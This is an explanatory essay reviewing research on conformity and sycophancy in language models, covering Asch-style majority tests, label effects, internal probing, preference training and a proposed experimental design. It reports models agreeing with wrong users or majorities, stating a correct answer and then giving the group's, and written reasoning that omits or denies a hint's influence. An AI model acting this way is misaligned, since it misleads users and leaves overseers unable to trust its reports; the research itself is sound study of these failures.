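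Because the sources' answers were uninformative on average, Bajaj and Tiganj describe the shifts as sensitivity to the label rather than to reliability. But a model saw each question separately and could not discover that the experts were right only half the time. Since experts usually do better than that, following them was reasonable, even though the experiment's design made it turn out badly.

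The benchmark for weighing evidence shows how accurate the members of each group would have to be to justify the group's influence. For Llama 3.3 70B on the reading questions, nine experts who gave a wrong answer moved the log-odds towards it by 7.97. A shift that large is justified if the experts are independent and each is right about 71 per cent of the time, which is a modest estimate for experts. The shift of 3.70 for other language models would require an accuracy of 60 per cent, and the shift of 2.31 for friends 56 per cent. If Llama's internal scores exaggerate its confidence, as Gemma's did in the test with cities, the implied accuracies are lower.

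These sums assume that the sources were independent, and experts who trained on the same textbooks may not be. Bajaj and Tiganj acknowledge that some of the deference could also be a habit of obeying anything with an authoritative name. But the experiment gives no reason to prefer that explanation, because the label that might trigger the habit is also good evidence. The same is true of the psychiatrists in the experiment with children's drawings and the medical director in the cascade task.

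### What a colour can and cannot show

A colour should carry no evidence about physics or logic, so the gap between blue and green majorities is more informative than the gap between experts and friends. It rules out the explanation that these models give each answer exactly the weight it deserves. It is consistent with the other three explanations and does not clearly favour a learned habit of agreeing.

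The models may have given the evidence the wrong weight. In ordinary conversation people mention what is relevant, so a prompt that introduces two groups and labels every answer by group suggests that the groups matter. A model could infer that one group had better information, or that the study's designers had given the groups different instructions. The mistake would then be about reliability, like the extra trust that Stallen's participants placed in fellow foreground perceivers.

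Soffer and colleagues prefer another explanation, that models learned the pattern from text in which people trust insiders and doubt outsiders. They note that a general tendency to please would not explain why a model follows a green majority less than an unlabelled one. This is a good argument against a simple habit of agreeing with everybody, but a weaker one against a habit of agreeing with one's own side, which could include keeping a distance from the other side, as Abrams's subjects did when they answered aloud.

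Belonging to a group is also different from having its approval. None of the prompts said that the blue participants would see the model's answer or mind if it disagreed, so the experiment did not vary the kind of cue that the functional definition of normative influence requires. Abrams's design suggests how to add one. The prompt could say that a computer had assigned the colours at random and that both groups had scored equally well on similar questions, and then state whether the blue group would see the model's reply. If the model preferred blue answers only when blue participants would read its reply, misjudged reliability would be a poor explanation. If the preference was just as strong when the reply was private, the colour would probably be affecting how much the model trusted the answers, or prompting it to imitate how people behave in groups.

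## Whether the model is acting out a known experiment

Many psychology textbooks and websites describe Asch's experiment, so a language model's training data probably includes many descriptions of it. If a prompt lists several participants who all give the same wrong answer, the model may continue the text as those descriptions often do, with the subject giving that answer too. This would be evidence that the model has learned about the experiment, but very little evidence of how it responds to a majority in ordinary use.

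In psychology, *demand characteristics* are cues that show a subject what result the experimenter expects. A subject who notices them may try to help by producing that result, like those who went along with the majority so as not to spoil Asch's experiment. The subject may also do the opposite, to show that he can't be fooled.

### Keeping the purpose hidden

Asch hid his purpose by presenting the experiment as a test of eyesight. Some confederates asked questions about the instructions to seem as new to the task as the subject. Asch also asked everyone, including the subjects, to keep the experiment secret afterwards, because he needed more students from the same colleges. He reports that they did so remarkably well.

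Some students in later studies had already learned about Asch in class. Researchers usually question subjects after the experiment and exclude those who recognised it, as Franzen and Mader did in Bern, but this depends on subjects admitting what they knew.

Researchers can vary how recognisable the Asch experiment is and see whether a model's answers change. They can't restrict the study to models that weren't trained on text about Asch, because there are probably none. Asking a model whether it recognises the experiment doesn't help much either, because it may recognise the experiment when asked even if the resemblance had no effect on its answer.

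### Naming the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tests this with PsyAgentBench, a benchmark of classic psychology experiments rewritten for language models. In the Asch test, five scripted participants give the same wrong answer in a shared transcript before the model answers. The system prompt presents the task either as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment or as a routine exercise.

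Bose also varied the content. One version uses Asch's lines, described in text. In the other, the model has to match strings of invented symbols, which it is unlikely to have seen in an account of the experiment. Some prompts include a one-sentence persona that describes the model as either warm, cooperative and attached to group harmony, or sceptical and comfortable with disagreement.

The table shows how often each model followed the majority, with 120 trials in each of the conditions without a persona.

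| Model and task | Not named | Named | Named, with agreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, lines | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, symbols | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, lines | 0.0% | 0.4% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, symbols | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, lines | 0.0% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B, symbols | 0.0% | 39.2% | 85.8% |

When the prompt did not name the experiment, all three models almost always gave the correct answer. Naming it made no real difference to either Llama model, but gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, went from never following the majority on questions about lines to following it 83.3 per cent of the time.

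That is more than twice the rate among Asch's subjects, who gave mostly correct answers. If gpt-oss-120B was acting out the experiment, it was reproducing the popular lesson that people conform rather than the actual result.

The agreeable persona had a large effect on Llama 3.3 70B, but mainly with the textbook lines. The model's conformity rate fell from 46.2 to 3.8 per cent when symbols replaced the lines. Bose points out that we would expect this from a model that recalls the particular experiment. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop, because the Llama models made more mistakes on the symbols when answering alone, which should have made them easier to influence.

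Bose contrasts this with gpt-oss-120B, which kept 89 per cent of its conformity on the symbols when it had the agreeable persona. Without the persona it kept less than half, so the familiar lines seem to have mattered to gpt-oss-120B as well.

The persona results provide little evidence about whether models have learned to want approval. Telling a model that it values group harmony is close to instructing it to agree, and the sceptical persona, which eliminated conformity in all three models, is close to an instruction not to agree. Bose accepts this and attributes both effects to the wording.

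### A name or an instruction

The name "Asch conformity experiment" may also have worked as an instruction, since a model that knew nothing about Asch might take the word "conformity" as a request to conform. Bose therefore claims only that the behaviour depends on the label, and treats recognition of the experiment as one possible reason for this.

The fall from 83.3 to 39.2 per cent on the symbols is some evidence that the experiment's name did not act only as an instruction, since the name was the same in both versions. Bose also tested gpt-oss-120B on the framing effect, which is people's tendency to choose a sure outcome when a problem describes gains and a gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses. The model showed this effect only when the prompt named the experiment. The word "framing" does not indicate which option to choose in either case, so the model probably drew on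 what it knew about the result.

But gpt-oss-120B did not act out every experiment a prompt named. Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The model's estimates of quantities it knew did not move, even when the prompt said the study was about anchoring bias. Perhaps the word "bias" served as a warning.

Bose proposes mislabelling a task, such as telling the model that the line test is a study of anchoring. If the model still followed the majority, the word "conformity" could not be the reason. Bose also has not tested whether a model can recognise an experiment from its structure alone and behave differently as a result.

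### Conformity without the name

Bose suggests that some of the conformity in earlier studies may have been a response to a label. This can't explain conformity in general, because models also conform when the prompt doesn't mention Asch. For example, Soffer and colleagues found an average conformity rate of 13.3 per cent with unlabelled participants. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested followed wrong majorities on factual questions, and those in Weng and colleagues' BenchForm did so on reasoning problems.

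Models that ignored the majority in Bose's unlabelled test have conformed in other studies. Llama 3.1 8B never followed the majority when judging Bose's lines, but it did so on 60 to 90 per cent of Ni and Zou's two-step factual questions, depending on whether its earlier answer was visible. Ni and Zou's prompts described the task as AI agents completing factual statements together.

gpt-oss-120B never followed the unlabelled majority when judging lines, but in YS's discussions of policies and social norms, 92 per cent of the objectors it played made supportive or neutral statements in public. YS's prompts described the objectors as wanting to fit in, although most still conformed when YS left that out. The two rates are not directly comparable, because staying neutral in a discussion is a much milder form of conformity than naming the wrong line.

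The tasks also differ in difficulty. A model can compare two stated lengths with near certainty, but a two-step question requires it to recall and combine two facts, and a policy discussion may have no correct answer. The same contrast appears within Ni and Zou's experiment, where three of the four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, never gave in on questions about capital cities but did on others, such as which country a person's birthplace is in, even though they had answered both kinds correctly when alone.

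*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* shows how much this matters for newer models. One sentence needed a word for how a student felt on seeing trigonometry problems in an exam. GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" when alone, but chose "anxiety" 96 per cent of the time after five participants had chosen it. Another sentence needed a word to follow "surprisingly" in a description of a plain-looking soup at a café. GPT-6 Sol chose "delicious" and never switched to "disgusting", even when ten participants chose it.

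These results fit poorly with the idea that models recognise Asch's design and play the part of his subject. "Disgusting" resembles his wrong lines more closely than "anxiety" does, so a model acting out the experiment should have chosen it at least occasionally. A model that recognised the experiment might instead resist because it treated the prompt as a test of independence, but that would not easily explain why it accepted "anxiety".

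Acting out Asch's experiment is a good explanation for conformity that appears only when a prompt names Asch and the majority is obviously wrong. It is less convincing when a model accepts a plausible answer from a group in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model might still be imitating how people generally behave in groups, which it could have learned from novels and internet forums without having read about Asch.

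### What Asch's subjects said

Asch could ask his subjects why they had yielded. According to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, he interviewed each of them after the trials, and asked whether they had known that the answer was wrong and why they had gone along with it. He sorted the reasons into three kinds:

- Distortion of perception: the subject came to see the majority's line as the correct one.
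- Distortion of judgment: the subject saw a different line as correct, but decided that he must be mistaken and the majority right.
- Distortion of action: the subject believed that the majority was wrong, but gave its answer anyway so as not to stand out.

Distortion of judgment is informational influence, because the subject takes the others' answers as evidence about the lines. Distortion of action, in which the subject gives an answer he disbelieves, is usually normative, though he may instead be trying to please the experimenter. Distortion of perception is harder to classify, since the subject may not notice that the others have influenced him.

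People's own accounts of such influence can be wrong. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016), a teaching summary of Asch's 1955 article, reports that every subject who conformed underestimated how often he had done so. They may have forgotten some of their answers or been embarrassed to admit them. If they misjudged how often they conformed, they may also have misjudged their reasons for conforming.

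### Knowing one answer and giving another

Some of gpt-oss-120B's responses resemble distortion of action. When Bose's prompt named Asch's experiment, the model sometimes stated the correct answer and then gave a different one. In one case it wrote that it was following the group's consensus although the correct line was 15 units long.

The model evidently judged the line correctly, but it may not have been seeking the group's approval. A model that knew the right answer but took the prompt as a request to demonstrate conformity would have written much the same thing.

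Ni and Zou looked for knowledge that models held internally but did not state. Their questions depend on an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital in the Sagrada Familia question, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. Ni and Zou examined the model's internal state just before it answered, using the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words the model is ready to produce. They measured how often the intermediate fact was among the top 100 candidates, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated place or university.

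In Qwen3.5-4B, the fact behind the model's original answer was present 85 percentage points more often than the unrelated fact, even though the model was about to give the majority's answer. The difference was 22 points in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 in Gemma-4-E4B. It was only 3 points in Llama 3.1 8B, but rose to 25 when Ni and Zou hid the model's earlier answer.

They also tried strengthening the intermediate fact inside models that had conformed. At the most effective strength, this brought back the original answer in 41 per cent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 per cent when they strengthened an unrelated fact. Strengthening the intermediate fact had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

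Ni and Zou write that the Qwen models appear to show public compliance without private acceptance, though they warn that representing a fact is not the same as believing the answer that follows from it. Distortion of judgment would fit the result just as well. Asch's subjects who decided that their eyes must be at fault could still see which line looked right. Likewise, a model might work out that the country is Spain and still give more weight to three peers that answer Rome. The result is better evidence against a counterpart of distortion of perception, in which the model would no longer represent its original premise.

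As a simple case of following instructions, the experiment also had a coordinator tell models what to report regardless of what they believed. They almost always obeyed. The intermediate fact was then much harder to detect, with a difference of 25 points in Qwen3.5-4B and 4 points or less in the other models. The three models that kept the original fact when they gave in to peers were therefore probably not just treating the peers' answer as an order. They could still have been following a subtler hint, because a model given an explicit order doesn't need to work out its own answer.

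### How far to trust written reasons

Models can give misleading replies when researchers ask them directly why they changed their answers, as Qwen2-72B's denials in BenchForm showed. A model's written reasoning may therefore not offer what Asch learned from interviewing his participants.

A stricter method is to plant the influence and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In another, the prompt told the model that it had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. The models changed to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Young then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the models acknowledged in their reasoning that they had relied on the hint.

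When models switched to the suggested answer, their written reasoning acknowledged the suggestion's influence in 69.7 per cent of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate was 53.9 per cent for the professor's opinion and 35.5 per cent for the supposed earlier answer. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the professor's influence almost half the time. A few of the missed cases may be coincidences, since a model can change its answer for other reasons and happen to choose the suggested one.

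These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young used a method that first searched for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, the acknowledgement rate for the professor rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. The tested models usually mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often judged that their reasoning did not present the professor's opinion as a basis for the answer.

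The wording of the hints may also affect how often models acknowledge them. In a similar test in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints in 39 per cent of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25 per cent. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit and so easier to notice and mention, and that differences in the judging and updates to the model may also have contributed.

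Researchers also need to read the reasoning, because the final answer often doesn't mention the influence. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answers for words connected with the hints. In 55.4 per cent of cases where a model gave the suggested answer, such words appeared only in the reasoning, compared with 0.5 per cent where they appeared only in the final answer. For gpt-oss-120B, they appeared in the reasoning in 93 per cent of 819 cases and never in the final answer. A short reply to a multiple-choice question may have no room for an explanation, so the omission need not mean that the model was hiding anything.

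None of Young's hints involved a majority. The professor's opinion is probably the closest, but it comes from one expert, whereas a majority may consist of people with no special knowledge.

Even a perfect acknowledgement rate would not show why a model changed its answer. A model could write "the professor chose C" and then answer C because it treats experts as reliable, has learned to agree with them, or takes the hint as an instruction. If it adds that the professor is probably right, that suggests informational influence, but the model may have learned that such a statement is acceptable when changing an answer.

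A model's stated reason is more useful when it suggests an experiment. If a model writes that it deferred because the others were experts, researchers can remove the others' expertise and see whether it still defers. The best evidence that gpt-oss-120B was responding to the name of Asch's experiment comes from a similar test, in which Bose removed the name and the model's conformity disappeared. That result would be just as informative if the model had never explained itself.

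## Whether training teaches agreement for its own sake

If language models have learned to agree for the sake of agreeing, most researchers suspect preference training is the cause, because it rewards answers that raters like.

### How a slight preference could become a habit

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers and slightly favour the ones that match the user's view. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, and it gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater will prefer the first answer to the second. If matching the user's view raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50 to 56 per cent, the reward model will add about 0.24 to the score of an agreeing answer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

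This last step can greatly magnify the preference. Developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In the textbook version of the method, training multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(score advantage ÷ strength of the penalty). With a penalty strength of 0.1, for instance, a mild preference among raters that gives an answer a score advantage of 0.24 multiplies its odds by about 11. A model that used to agree with mistaken users 20 per cent of the time would then do so about 74 per cent of the time.

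Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd workers had compared for the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and the researchers estimated how well each feature predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Workers were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

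The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. This figure probably exaggerates the model's bias towards agreement, because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no details. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

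Crowd workers also chose some answers that agreed with misconceptions they had not stated themselves. Those answers could not have flattered them, so the persuasive writing probably misled them. Training on such choices could teach a model to write persuasive false answers without teaching it to seek approval.

Using the reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During Claude 2's actual training, the model became more likely to tailor feedback to the user's tastes and repeat the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage of training began, so earlier stages probably contributed.

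### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model had started flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial had liked the new model, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

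These users were rating replies to their own messages, so the case fits the proposed mechanism better than the crowd workers' choices do. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of past conversations, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The company also reduced much of the harm by editing the system prompt before it restored the old model, so instructions could offset part of whatever the training had done.

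### What raters reward

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human preferences, including the Anthropic data, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in a dataset from annotators in five countries. It was often largest where the user was right, so raters frequently had a good reason to reward agreement.

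A model could still learn from such data to agree without checking the claim, because agreeing will usually earn a reward if users are right in most comparisons. Some of the data also rewarded unwarranted agreement directly. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, agreeable answers had a 23.4-point advantage on Chatbot Arena, but a slight disadvantage in the five-country data.

Raters also favoured agreeable answers more strongly when the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement. Unreceptiveness is a cue about what the user will approve of, and models responded to it too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on messages that called for correction or challenge. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from unreceptive users and 14.0 per cent of those from the most receptive users. Normative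 influence predicts this difference, but the two groups of messages also differed in other ways. The unreceptive users may have sounded more certain, and sounding certain is weak evidence of being right.

Adding a short profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 47.9 per cent. Preference training is standard for assistants like these, so it evidently does not always give a model a strong habit of agreeing.

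In another experiment, the researchers changed only the reward. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B on scores from an AI judge, whose written criteria emphasised either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. Claude Opus wrote the criteria, which did not mention sycophancy, but those for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites and 37.9 per cent for those trained with a neutral judge.

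This is good evidence that rewards can teach agreement, but the effect was small even though the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce it. Another 20 values, picked at random, had effects in both directions.

### The same model at different stages

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They measured how often the models abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often they agreed with the user's opinions, and how often they flattered or indulged users who asked for advice.

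| Test and model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Objections, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Objections, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
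| Advice, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from the earlier stages of training. They point out that by the end of instruction tuning, the models had already reached at least 92 per cent of the scores they had after preference training.

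That percentage makes the later stages look less important than they were. The opinion questions had two possible answers, so a model choosing at random would agree with the user half the time. OLMo 3 was 29.6 points above that level after instruction tuning and 43.5 points above it at the end. Most of that increase came in the last stage, which rewards answers that a computer can check rather than answers that people approve of, so a late rise in agreement is not necessarily a response to raters.

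The preference stage may not involve raters either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training, a much larger rise than Yang and colleagues found. Most of the preference data paired a large model's answer, labelled as preferred, with a much smaller model's answer, labelled as rejected. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the full dataset, while training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged produced less than half the effect. The ratio of the two source models' sycophancy rates predicted how sycophantic the trained model became.

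*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an attempt to trace OLMo 3's sycophancy to individual training answers. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the sycophancy only slightly. OLMo 3 seems to have picked up a general tendency to agree from the model whose answers it learned to prefer. That model might have acquired the tendency from human raters, but OLMo 3 could acquire it without any rater favouring agreement in its own training.

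The results also differ because researchers use the word "sycophancy" for different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these behaviours in 13 versions of open models from five families. In one test, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" appeared before the question. Every base model moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable person. The sources kept the same order of influence after later training. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that professors are more often right, so this deference looks informational.

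In the other test, the user objected after the model had answered. Base models largely kept their answers when the user only expressed doubt, but every later version gave up its answer more often than its base model did. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions abandoned firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones. If the objection had influenced every answer with the same strength, whether as evidence or through habit, weakly held answers would have changed more often. The models may instead have treated the objection as an implied instruction to change the answer.

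### Majorities before and after tuning

In a similar comparison using majorities, Zhu and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version followed a wrong majority less often than the base model in all four model families, though the reduction was small in Mistral and Qwen2. Tuning also reduced Llama 3 8B's agreement with a user's mistaken belief from 63.2 to 25.2 per cent. The tuned versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 had also been through preference training. If that training were the main source of conformity, we would expect them to conform more than their base models.

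However, a lower conformity rate does not show that the majority's influence has weakened, because the same influence changes fewer answers when a model is surer of them. Yao and colleagues found that later training makes models firmer in their answers, and they cite work by Marez and colleagues that found this to be the main change.

The base models' conformity shows that a model can follow a majority without preference training. It supports a rival explanation, that models imitate human text in which people go along with groups, but does not establish it. A base model that reads "I choose B" five times may just continue the pattern, as it would with any repeated phrase.

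### From users to third parties

Even if preference training teaches a model to agree with users, that tendency may not extend to other people whose opinions appear in the prompt. A few studies have varied whose opinion the prompt includes.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models exam questions along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The models chose that answer on 63.7 per cent of questions on average. A further test attributed the same kind of belief either to the user ("I believe") or to someone else ("they believe"). All seven models agreed more with the user, by an average of 13.6 per cent. Three of them (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) were base models, so rewards for pleasing users cannot be the only reason for the difference.

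In Wang and colleagues' study, the user's claimed expertise changed agreement by no more than 4.4 per cent in any model. A model that weighs evidence should have responded more to expertise, as Yao and colleagues' models did to professors. The wording may explain some of this discrepancy. Yao and colleagues described their unreliable speaker as someone who gets such questions wrong almost every time, whereas Wang and colleagues used milder descriptions, such as a novice who had just started exploring the topic.

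Atwell and colleagues compared the effect of a user's opinion with that of a named third person's, and the results varied widely between models. The table shows how far each opinion moved the model's probability estimate, in log-odds.

| Model | Third person's opinion | Extra shift when the opinion was the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
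| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The two small Llama models responded strongly to users but hardly at all to a third person, so any habit they had of agreeing with users did not extend to that person. A unanimous group might have had more influence than one person did.

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on estimates that fitted its other stated probabilities. The extra shift for users, which is the shift for a user minus the shift for a third person, fell from 1.16 to 0.12. By that measure, the training almost eliminated the model's sycophancy. But the shift for a third person rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the model had become much more responsive to other people's opinions, which could make it more likely to follow a majority.

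Zhu and colleagues found that adding a second, different wrong answer to the prompt weakened the influence of a majority in some models and cut the tuned Llama 3's agreement with users from 25.2 to 12.4 per cent. Agreement with majorities and agreement with users could therefore have a common cause. But the second answer also shows that the sources disagree, which is a reason to trust them less in both cases.

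None of these experiments trained a model to agree with users and then measured whether it followed a majority more than an otherwise identical model did, so the link between sycophancy and conformity is plausible but unproven.

### Departures from Bayesian updating

Sycophancy can also be measured as an error in reasoning. Atwell and colleagues asked models how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred, and how likely that evidence would be if the outcome did not occur. They used Bayes' rule to calculate what each model should conclude from its own estimates and compared this with its actual conclusion. They then added the user's opinion and checked whether the gap grew.

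Without any opinion from the user, the typical gap between a model's estimate and the calculated value was already large, between 0.20 and 0.45 on a 0-to-1 probability scale, depending on the model. The user's opinion changed this gap by between −0.03 and +0.06. When the opinion raised an estimate that was already too high, the error generally grew. When the estimate was too low, raising it usually brought it closer to the calculated value. Atwell and colleagues rightly treat such improvements as accidental.

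This measure works even on questions that have no agreed answer, such as moral ones. But the calculated value gives the user's opinion no weight, so a model that reasonably treats the opinion as weak evidence will appear to make an error. The size of the error also doesn't show whether the model was seeking approval or combining probabilities badly.

### Patterns inside the model

To find where a user's opinion changes a model's answer, Wang and colleagues estimated which answer Llama 3.1 8B favoured after each of its 32 layers. The model came to favour the correct answer in the later layers when the prompt contained no opinion. If the prompt included a user's wrong opinion, the model never strongly favoured the correct answer, and from about layer 19 it favoured the user's answer.

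They then replaced the activity at layer 32 with activity from the same question without the user's opinion. Agreement with the user fell by 36 per cent, and the reverse replacement raised it to 47 per cent. But layer 32 is the last layer, where the model has almost finished choosing its answer, so replacing the activity there is close to replacing the answer. The result therefore doesn't help much to explain how the opinion affected the answer.

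In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise for the user. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts that the models knew. For each behaviour, they averaged a model's internal activity with and without the behaviour, and took the difference between the two averages as the behaviour's direction. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07), while praise had its own direction throughout.

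Adding the direction for false agreement to Qwen3-30B's activity changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 points across layers, and changed no other behaviour by more than about one point on average. The researchers found similar patterns in Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that each behaviour can change independently of the others.

That conclusion is well supported for praise, but less so for the two kinds of agreement. Before the intervention, Qwen3-30B agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. If a single internal mechanism controlled all agreement, strengthening it would increase only agreement with false claims, because the model already agreed with every true one. Weakening it would reduce only agreement with true claims. Vennemeyer and colleagues found these same changes in their main test. A harder test, in which the model began by agreeing with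 many false claims, gives better evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate, but the effects there were less selective.

Even two fully separate directions would not establish two motives. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the claim is true, and a model that can answer correctly will represent that difference whatever its reason for agreeing. Bito and colleagues' directions for publicness and information may also differ only because the prompts were about different things. A person who agrees with his boss about football and about tax has different thoughts each time, but he may be trying to please the boss in both cases.

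The number of patterns also varies between models that behave alike. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement on factual questions with agreement on matters of opinion, and reports a more unified pattern in Gemma 3 12B and more distinct ones in Llama 3.1 8B. This difference is not good evidence that Llama has two reasons to agree with users and Gemma only one. A single pattern that represents "give the other person's answer" could be the last step both in a model that trusts the other person and in one that has learned to please.

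## A set of tests that separates the explanations

Most experiments on conformity in language models change one thing at a time, such as whether the ballot is secret or which colour the group has, and the results usually fit at least two of the four explanations. The design proposed below varies four things together. Its parts come from existing experiments, but no published study appears to have combined them.

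### Four things to vary

The questions should have two options and a known correct answer, such as which of two cities lies further north. The experimenter first measures how confident the model is on each question when it answers alone, using separate conversations, and drops the questions on which it is practically certain. Every later prompt lists five sources that all give the same answer. The prompts differ only in how they describe the sources, the readers and the task.

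Reliability and independence determine how much the five answers are worth as evidence. The benchmark gives the correct weight for each description:

| What the experimenter tells the model about the five answers | Correct weight in log-odds |
|---|---|
| A computer picked one option at random, and all five sources had to give it | 0 |
| One source, right 70 per cent of the time, answered, and the other four copied it | 0.85 |
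| All five answered independently, each right 60 per cent of the time | 2.03 |
| All five answered independently, each right 70 per cent of the time | 4.24 |

In the random version, one draw decides all five answers. Five separate draws would all agree only one time in 16, so a model might reasonably treat a prompt that reported such a result as implausible.

The sources are either five people or five instruments with the same stated accuracy, such as navigation programs. With instruments, only an automatic grader reads the reply. With people, either only the grader reads it, the five people read it and want everyone to answer independently, or they read it and hope everyone will agree. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of the people's wish for agreement from the effect of being watched.

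The experimenter also presents the task either as ordinary work, such as checking entries for an atlas, or as a replication of Asch's conformity experiment. In every prompt, the experimenter tells the model to give the answer it judges correct, so a model that goes along with the group against its own judgment is disregarding an instruction.

This makes 32 versions of each question, which is manageable. Kumaran and colleagues put each of 2,000 questions to Gemma 3 12B in 36 versions. Shao and colleagues spent $99.45 to have four commercial models answer 2,976 problems in four versions each.

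### What each explanation predicts

| Comparison | Weighing evidence correctly | Learned habit of agreeing | Misweighting evidence | Acting out a role or experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources instead of copies of one | Follows them more, by the correct amount | Little or no change | Follows them more, by the wrong amount, or no change | Little or no change |
| Random answers instead of no answers | No effect | Follows people's answers | May follow people's and instruments' answers alike | Follows them if the role calls for it |
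| People instead of equally accurate instruments | No difference | Follows people more | No difference, unless it misjudges people's accuracy | Follows people more |
| Readers who want agreement instead of a private grader | No difference | Follows people more | No difference | Follows people more if the role calls for it |
| Asch's experiment instead of ordinary work | No difference | No difference | No difference | Large difference |

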